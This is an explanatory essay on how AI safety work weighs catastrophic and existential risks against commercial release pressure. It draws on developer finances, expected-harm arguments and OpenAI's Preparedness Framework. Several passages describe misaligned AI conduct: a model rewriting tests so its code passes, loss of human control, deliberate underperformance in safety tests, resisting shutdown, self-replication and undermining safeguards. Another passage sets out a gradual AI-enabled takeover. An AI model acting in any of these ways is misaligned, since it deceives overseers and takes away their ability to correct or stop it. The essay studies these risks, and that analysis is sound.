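# Prioritising catastrophic AI risks against commercial deployment pressures

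## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. The possible harms range from a chatbot leaking one person's medical records to human extinction, and the people trying to prevent them have too little money, staff and time to address them all at once, so they have to prioritise. Some argue that the gravest dangers should come first because nobody recovers from them. Some add that companies selling AI will deal with the lesser dangers anyway, since their customers notice them, but will neglect the gravest. Judging either claim requires knowing what "gravest" means, where the dangers come from, and what pushes a company to release a model sooner than it otherwise would.

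### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would harm people on a very large scale, though writers set the threshold differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sets it at roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today, while companies and legislators use much lower figures. The chapter counts everyone affected, not just those killed. The influenza pandemic of 1918, one of its examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3% to 6% of everyone then alive, and meets the threshold only because it infected many more. Another example, a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, would directly affect 10% of humanity only in China or India. The 10% figure is probably best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

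An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If AI let a dictatorship watch its citizens so closely that no revolt could ever succeed, and the regime then spread over the whole world, people might live in some comfort but would permanently lose any say in their future. Grey and Segerie count such a regime as existential, along with human extinction and AI systems that permanently disempower humanity. The loss must be permanent, so the Black Death would not qualify, because Europe recovered after losing a third of its people.

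Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" only for disasters that allow recovery, so by their definition no risk is both catastrophic and existential. Many other writers treat existential risks as the worst catastrophic risks. The broader definition is more convenient because it is often impossible to tell in advance whether survivors would rebuild.

Aviation became safe largely because engineers studied crashes. An existential catastrophe is permanent, so people cannot learn from one and try again. They have to prevent it without ever having seen one, and they will find it hard to check whether their precautions did anything. Other AI harms are already happening. The AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers want to prioritise improbable but enormous disasters alongside work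 on present harms, and that people disagree about the balance.

### Misuse, misalignment and structural pressure

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. For example, a criminal might have a model find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program to exploit it. The model may be working exactly as its makers designed it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors in the October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale that attackers had already used AI to discover vulnerabilities, generate malware and evade detection, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

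Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a model trained to write software and rewarded whenever the software passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests, even though nobody intended harm. This does little damage in a coding exercise, but it matters more when the model has real responsibilities. Anthropic says in the same prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including research on safety. Misaligned behaviour there could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down AI systems.

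The third source is competitive pressure on firms or states. For example, two companies may each want three months to test a new model, but both release after one because each expects the other to do so. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" between firms or nations can drive reckless decisions.

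Whether a race is itself a source of risk depends partly on how risks are counted. Grey and Segerie's third category is systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or power concentrated in a few hands, and they treat races as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. This fits the case of the two companies, where the direct cause of harm is a misused or misaligned model that two more months of testing might have caught. If the race were also treated as a source, adding up probabilities by source would count that accident twice. But the amplifier view fits war less well. Two rival states might arm against each other because neither can tell how far the other's military AI has advanced, until a border incident turns into a general war. The rivalry would then have caused the harm without a criminal misusing a model or a model escaping its makers.

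The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A model that obeys its user perfectly does not stop a user with bad aims, and better training will not persuade a rival to wait. However, Grey and Segerie cite a review by Slattery and colleagues of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

### Who works on safety

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, employ their own safety researchers, who have the fullest access to the models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities and advise ministers. Academics contribute methods and criticism, mostly from work on smaller models, since universities can rarely pay to train large ones. Philanthropic funders support non-profit research groups, independent evaluators and some academics.

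These groups are less separate than they look. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes a lack of trust in independent safety groups, because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and much of the research community draws on the same investors and funders. If that is right, the groups may well overlook the same problems.

Nobody can attend to all 1,600 risks on the list. Specialists cannot easily change fields. For example, a biologist who knows how to screen orders for dangerous DNA cannot switch next month to studying how a neural network represents its goals. Money that pays ten people to study cyberattacks cannot also pay people to study war. Time is limited too, since a safeguard that arrives a year after the model it was meant for protects nobody during that year. Even people who refuse to rank the risks do so implicitly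 through what they work on.

### Commercial deployment pressure

Commercial deployment pressure is any financial incentive for a developer to release models sooner, more widely or with fewer limits than it would if it considered only safety. The financial accounts of the two best-known developers give some idea of how strong this pressure is.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Customers used the models more, but contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new versions reduced the increase by about $600 million. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became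 a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the $68 billion that Anthropic would earn in a year at the same rate.

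Despite these numbers, Anthropic does not need to rush out a model next month to stay solvent. Its operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and without those charges it would have made a profit. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it must spend in the coming year. But its commitments suit a company several times larger, so it has to grow, and to do that it has to sell better models.

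OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has less financial room. Its revenue for the same quarter rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relies on an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so $17 billion and $10 billion are only roughly comparable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports the loss given in its title, which means OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts the previous quarter's loss at $10.1 billion, so the loss had not yet begun to shrink despite rapid growth in sales.

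Rivals set much of a developer's timetable for releasing models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic's quarterly sales first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. By November, OpenAI had regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts. When a lead lasts only a few months, each month of extra testing uses up much of it. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describes a "treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between developers and credits this competition with much of AI's rapid progress. Customers who get better models at lower prices have reason to agree.

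Investors are watching the same race. They were unnerved when OpenAI's quarterly growth slowed to 18% in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). OpenAI has since postponed its stock-market listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing in history. Its shares rose enough that day to value it briefly at more than $2 trillion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Investors who buy at that price are paying for models that do not exist yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails (*Anthropic Files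 Its S-1*, 2026).

Waiting can put a developer at a commercial disadvantage, but developers sometimes wait anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026 over safety concerns, even though it had a stock market listing in prospect and a rival saw no need to slow down. Mills also notes that companies whose products prove unsafe may face civil or criminal liability, which gives them a commercial reason to take care.

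### How the question arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its standard definition. It sorts disasters by how many people they affect and how severely, and lists a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) alongside nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Bostrom already suspected that markets would supply too little protection, since everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, whoever pays for it. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extended the scale to include all future generations. On that scale, even a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh very large benefits to people now alive. Many readers find this conclusion compelling, while many others take it as a sign that the premises are flawed.

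*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated AI safety as an engineering problem. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote it with five other machine-learning researchers. They used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. They thought researchers could make progress on such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. That made the field respectable to people who had no patience for talk of superintelligence, but it left open whether a solution for the robot would also work for anything that could threaten a civilisation.

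Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) examines how 29 directions of technical research might help humanity survive, and what harmful side effects each might have. They concluded that progress in a direction does not guarantee a benefit to survival, even where the work makes AI systems safer in the everyday sense. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Their scheme puts races and accidents caused by careless organisations on the same level as misuse and misalignment.

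By October 2026, Anthropic was warning investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down even there. It also admitted that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A company cannot pay for damage on that scale, so it may not weigh such damage as heavily as the people who would suffer it.

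Three questions remain. The first is how to rank dangers that differ widely in likelihood, severity and how much extra work on them would help. The second is which dangers then rank highest. The leading candidates are human extinction, permanent loss of control and war between great powers. The third is whether the market will neglect those dangers in particular, so that people outside the companies, or safety staff within them, should work on them first.

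## Ranking risks by expected harm

The usual way to compare dangers that differ in both likelihood and severity is by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another has a 20% chance of killing 1 million. The expected toll is 80 million deaths for the first and 200,000 for the second. By this measure, the first danger is 400 times as bad, even though it is only a twentieth as likely.

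Each expected toll is an average over many imagined worlds that face the same danger, not a forecast. In the first case, the real toll will be either 8 billion or nothing, and most probably nothing. Expected tolls are useful because people have to choose what to work on before they know how things will turn out.

The ranking depends on the 1% probability of extinction, which nobody can measure because there are no past human extinctions to count. The two risks have equal expected deaths when that probability is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000 (200,000 divided by 8 billion). A probability of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than in the example, still gives 800,000 expected deaths and the same ranking, but 0.001% gives 80,000 and reverses it.

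Probability here means how confident a reasonable person should be, given the present evidence. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. It adds, following work by Toby Ord and two colleagues, that an estimate of a very small risk may itself be wrong. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that an argument that AI cannot cause extinction is sound. If the chance of extinction is 1% if the argument fails, the overall chance is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is four times the break-even figure. The engineer would have to be more than 99.75% sure to get below that figure, and few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence. However, the same reasoning can lift almost any frightening scenario above a low threshold, so it gives good reason not to dismiss a danger but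 is a poor guide to how large the danger is.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure of severity. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill few people, so it would score close to zero in the example. Ranking dangers also doesn't settle which ones to work on, since a terrible danger that no amount of work can reduce is a poor place to spend money.

### Why extinction may count for more than its death toll

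The example counts only the 8 billion people who would die. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the opposite. If only deaths matter, most people are right, because with today's population the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war might still have nearly all of human history ahead of them, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

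Bostrom classifies risks by scope (how many people a disaster threatens, including later generations), severity and probability. A car theft and a fatal crash can each affect one person, but the theft is endurable and the crash is crushing. An existential risk is also crushing, and it affects all, or almost all, future generations.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom supposes that Earth could support a billion people for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. This is his most cautious figure, since it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. He proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not think the rule is absolute, because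 there are other moral aims, but he intends it to help people who want to benefit humanity as a whole decide where to put their effort.

The calculation is valid only if lives are usually good, if their value adds up, and if it makes no difference when a person lives or whether that person would otherwise have existed. Bostrom acknowledges that he is simplifying. He also mentions reasons for avoiding extinction that do not require counting unborn people. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the human future as a shared project that includes science, the arts and the hope of a more just society, and thinks we owe it some loyalty. Such reasons may persuade people who find the 10^16 figure absurd, but they don't show how much prevention is worth.

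Another criticism comes from people who do care about the very long term. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but would be more authoritarian and make the whole of the future 5% worse. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, giving up 5% of the future's value to save about 1%. The rule would be safe if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. The paper gives several reasons to doubt this, including that rival groups may divide up the future's resources and use them well or badly. If the paper is right, preventing extinction remains a top priority, but other permanent changes, such as who ends up controlling the most powerful AI systems, deserve equal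 priority.

### Irreversibility

Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so all the work on it has to be done beforehand. This matters for the ranking even if future generations count for nothing. Suppose two dangers have the same expected death toll over the next fifty years, but one is a series of accidents that each kill 100,000 people and the other is a single event that kills everyone. Investigating the first accident may prevent most of the later ones, so an estimate that ignores this learning overstates the danger from the series.

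Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that people are badly prepared for disasters that leave no second chance. Wars, plagues and industrial accidents shaped their institutions and fears, and all of these left survivors who could learn from them. Smaller events can provide some evidence about the worst disasters. Small asteroid strikes, for example, help astronomers estimate how often a large one will come. Minor AI failures may be similarly useful if the worst failure would have the same causes. But a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would give no such warning.

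Irreversibility is a good reason to start work early, but some early precautions do more harm than good. Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services or limits on civil liberties, and might increase the total risk by doing so.

### What prevention is worth to people alive today

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when deciding whether a road safety measure is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the same method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. It starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% for the century and 1.85% for the next decade. An average American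 would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They next consider a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million people. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already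 alive, which is more than the package costs even if benefits to foreigners and people not yet born are excluded.

Most of these inputs are cautious. With assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over twenty times the cost. The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible, but it is a guess, and the package's costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

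We can also conclude little about AI in particular from this result, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. Using the same values, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody could check afterwards whether the spending had achieved it.

Shulman and Thornley think that adding future generations to strengthen the case would justify too much. If the loss of future people outweighs everything else, a government should also build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them, and voters would vote that government out. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would win support and reduce existential risk by almost as much.

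Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI's dangers and looks for the best level of spending to reduce them. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he asks what a purely selfish person would pay to reduce it.

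In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction at the end of the period. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would bring them as much benefit if they consumed it. That condition can be written as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction that remains. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption at today's level, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average yearly consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

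This rough version treats η as fixed, although it depends on how much people already spend. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody does anything, and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This level is much higher than in the rough version, mainly because η turns out to be 0.275.

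Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |

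Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The optimal spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion. Jones estimates the most that is worth spending, whereas Shulman and Thornley only assess whether a particular list of measures is worth buying.

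Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, his approximation puts the best level of spending at zero once the risk falls below about a third of 1%, a threshold more than a hundred times the break-even probability in the opening example. A danger can therefore rank first by expected deaths and still not justify any spending, if money does very little to reduce it. Jones's baseline is rather pessimistic about this, because it assumes that removing a quarter of the total risk takes a whole year's GDP. If the first few billion dollars of research achieved much more per dollar than that, some spending would make sense at far lower levels of risk. His 1% risk is also low compared with the median answer of 5% or 10% in a large survey of AI researchers.

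### Background risk and the "time of perils"

Unlike the arguments of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, Bostrom's much larger estimates depend on counting future generations. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these estimates are badly inflated. In *High risk, low reward*, he grants that future people count fully, but argues that someone who believes humanity is in great danger should expect less benefit from reducing it, because another disaster may soon follow the one we prevented.

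His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The r cancels out, so the benefit is f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

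Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. If the risk is instead 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of life, or 5 billion lives at his population of a billion, and the same reduction is worth 50 lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk below about one in 600,000 per century, which nobody alive today can arrange for centuries in the distant future.

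He applies the same correction to a published estimate for biosecurity. In the most favourable of its three models, a $250 billion programme saved a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. With a background risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the programme goes from being far cheaper than them to being roughly comparable or more expensive.

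The standard reply is that the risk will not stay high, because humanity is passing through a "time of perils" in which it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to manage it, and will be fairly safe if it gets through. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life, instead of the tenth of a century in his original result. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the figure falls to three centuries, because humanity would have only about a 1% chance of reaching safety. He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. It is worth doing almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person might as well enjoy the time left because survival is close to hopeless.

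Some writers hope that the risk will fall as humanity becomes wiser. Thorstad reasonably objects that they say little about how humanity would become wiser or why that would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Others expect the risk to fall because richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that new technology causes most of the risk, and that countries tend to leave each other to pay for protecting everyone.

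He leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his papers, distinguishes dangers that persist for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids, from dangers that come with a transition. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be the second kind. If people survive it, they may not have to face it again, and a well-behaved system might also protect them from other threats. The reply gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, its author said it was just a subjective judgement.

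Even a 5% chance of the two-century scenario would make the same reduction worth about eight centuries, eighty times its value without that chance. Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version is enough to restore astronomical values in his models. He has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown the risk will fall, but his opponents only need to show that it might.

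Even if the objection is correct, it lowers the priority of preventing extinction but does not remove it, because it reduces only the extra weight that comes from counting future generations. The 80 million expected deaths in the opening example are all of people alive now, so background risk over later centuries does not change that number.

Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, but the gap is narrower if the risk of extinction stays high. At a 20% risk per century, a war killing everyone destroys an expected four centuries of future life, and the survivors of a war killing 99% might need that long just to rebuild. People who believe the danger will stay high therefore have less reason to treat extinction as fundamentally different from other enormous disasters.

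### Tiny probabilities and unknown ones

Large enough stakes can make any probability seem worth acting on, however small. Bostrom thinks the future could hold at least 10^52 lives if space settlement and digital minds are possible. Even if there is only a 1% chance that he is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Nobody could detect such a small reduction. Many people conclude that ranking risks by expected harm is flawed in such cases, and philosophers call the willingness to do it anyway "fanaticism".

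One way to stop tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating expected value is to put an upper limit on value, so that a future a trillion times larger is not a trillion times better. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes this as intuitive but awkward. With a limit, what we should do today depends on how many happy aliens exist, since they may already have brought total value close to it. There also seems to be no corresponding limit on how bad suffering can be. A very small chance of a future full of suffering could then outweigh all the good that people might achieve, making human survival bad in expectation. A simpler solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities, although nobody has convincingly explained where to set the threshold.

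This is a serious problem for arguments that rest on 10^52 lives, but it barely affects the opening example, because one per cent is not a tiny probability. One person's work may change that probability only slightly, but the same is true of ordinary safety measures. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation, which would be a good result for a road safety project.

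Not knowing the probability at all is a harder problem. Suppose three estimates of the chance of extinction seem equally credible: 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. Their average is about 0.34%, more than a hundred times the break-even figure, and nearly all of it comes from the first estimate. The ranking therefore tends to depend on the highest estimate that people take seriously. This is sensible if that estimate rests on some evidence, but it also gives careless pessimists a lot of influence.

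Averaging can also work against Thorstad. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which gives humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. A tenth of Stern's rate gives about a 61% chance of survival. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 31%. A steady risk of about 0.024% per year would give the same chance, much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's.

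Some people would rather not average over possible outcomes. A person who dislikes unknown odds may prefer malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000, to research that might do nothing. Another might choose the option with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects that rule because extinction is possible whatever we do, so following it would mean acting as if the world were about to end and enjoying the time left.

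A preference for known odds lowers the priority of preventing extinction, and a strong enough preference removes that priority. But the preference matters less when choosing between two speculative AI dangers, since neither has known odds.

Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms is a more serious problem. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection technology. It could save the Earth, but people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and some of those most worried about extinction oppose developing it for that reason. If nobody can tell whether a piece of safety research raises or lowers the risk, the size of the danger is no reason to fund it. This counts against particular projects but doesn't change the ranking of dangers.

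### Giving future people less weight

Many people believe that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about whether more happy people come into existence. On these person-affecting views, killing someone is terrible, but a person who never exists has lost nothing. Thorstad rightly thinks this neutrality may defeat arguments that rest on astronomical numbers of possible lives, because even ten million billion of them count for nothing if a possible life has no claim on us.

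The people who die in the catastrophe still count. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people remains 400 times worse than a 20% chance of losing 1 million, and the calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley barely change. But extinction is no longer much worse than a disaster that comes close to it. A war that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, so building refuges to help a few people survive loses much of its appeal. Someone with this view should worry about anything that could kill billions, largely regardless of whether it would cause extinction.

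Other objections apply however much future people matter. Some philosophers deny that many small claims can add up to outweigh one large claim. They might object to letting one identifiable person die to give each of 8 billion people a slightly better chance of survival. Others hold that certain duties come first. For example, a company whose chatbot has injured its users may owe them compensation before it pays for research on extinction. On either view, preventing extinction may not take priority in a particular choice, however large the expected harm. But a charitable foundation would have little reason to depart from the ranking by expected harm if it has injured nobody and is choosing between two dangers whose victims it cannot identify.

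## Criteria written into company frameworks and law

Frontier developers and legislators also have to decide which AI risks to address first. Most set conditions that a risk must meet, and calculating expected harm is rare. A risk that fails the conditions can be left out, however large its expected harm.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five conditions, which it based partly on a similar document from Meta:

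- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
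- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's conditions don't include probability. A risk is plausible if someone can describe how it would come about, so dangers with a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance can both pass. The severity condition sets only a minimum, which a disaster that kills 5,000 people meets just as human extinction does. OpenAI set this minimum high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with many smaller harms through other policies.

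OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A High rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could threaten human control.

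OpenAI lists five more capabilities as Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the conditions for tracking. They are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in safety tests, surviving and replicating while resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and helping people to make nuclear or radiological weapons. The first four bear directly on loss of control. OpenAI promises to study how each capability could cause harm, develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. It says it does not yet understand the threats from long-range autonomy and self-replication well enough to track them.

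A risk's measurability can strongly affect whether a company tracks it. OpenAI used to track nuclear risks but moved them to its research list in 2025, for reasons unrelated to how many people a nuclear weapon could kill. It said that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

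### One risk that passes and one that fails

OpenAI tracks the risk that a model could coach a person with basic training in biology through releasing a known pathogen, because the risk meets all five of OpenAI's criteria for doing so. It is plausible, since each step from the advice to the outbreak is easy to describe. It is measurable, because OpenAI can test how much a model helps with five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release. It is severe, because an outbreak could kill thousands of people. It is also net new, although governments made biological weapons long before modern AI. OpenAI counts a harm as new if it comes within reach of a new kind of perpetrator, and a novice with the tools of 2021 would probably have failed. Finally, the harm is irremediable, because nobody can recall an infectious pathogen after its release.

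In one scenario, a few executives and officials control the best AI systems and use them over fifteen years to replace the employees, civil servants and soldiers whose cooperation they used to need. By the end, nobody can remove them from power. This is plausible and arguably net new, since earlier rulers depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to obey. It is not instantaneous, but a harm can also qualify by being irremediable, as a permanent regime would be. During the early years, however, elections or competition law could still reverse the trend, so a developer could honestly say that remedies exist.

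The severity criterion is a bigger obstacle to covering takeovers. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a bloodless takeover in a growing economy might cause little of any of these.

The measurability criterion excludes the risk of an AI-enabled takeover, even a violent one. The abilities that make such a takeover possible, such as drafting reports and managing staff, are also useful for ordinary office work. Testing the model cannot distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones, because the danger depends on who controls the model and what they do with it.

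OpenAI does not discuss this case, but it reached a similar result for persuasion, which it used to track. In 2025 it decided that persuasion did not meet its conditions and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on usage rules and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The list may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

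### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voiced support for the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

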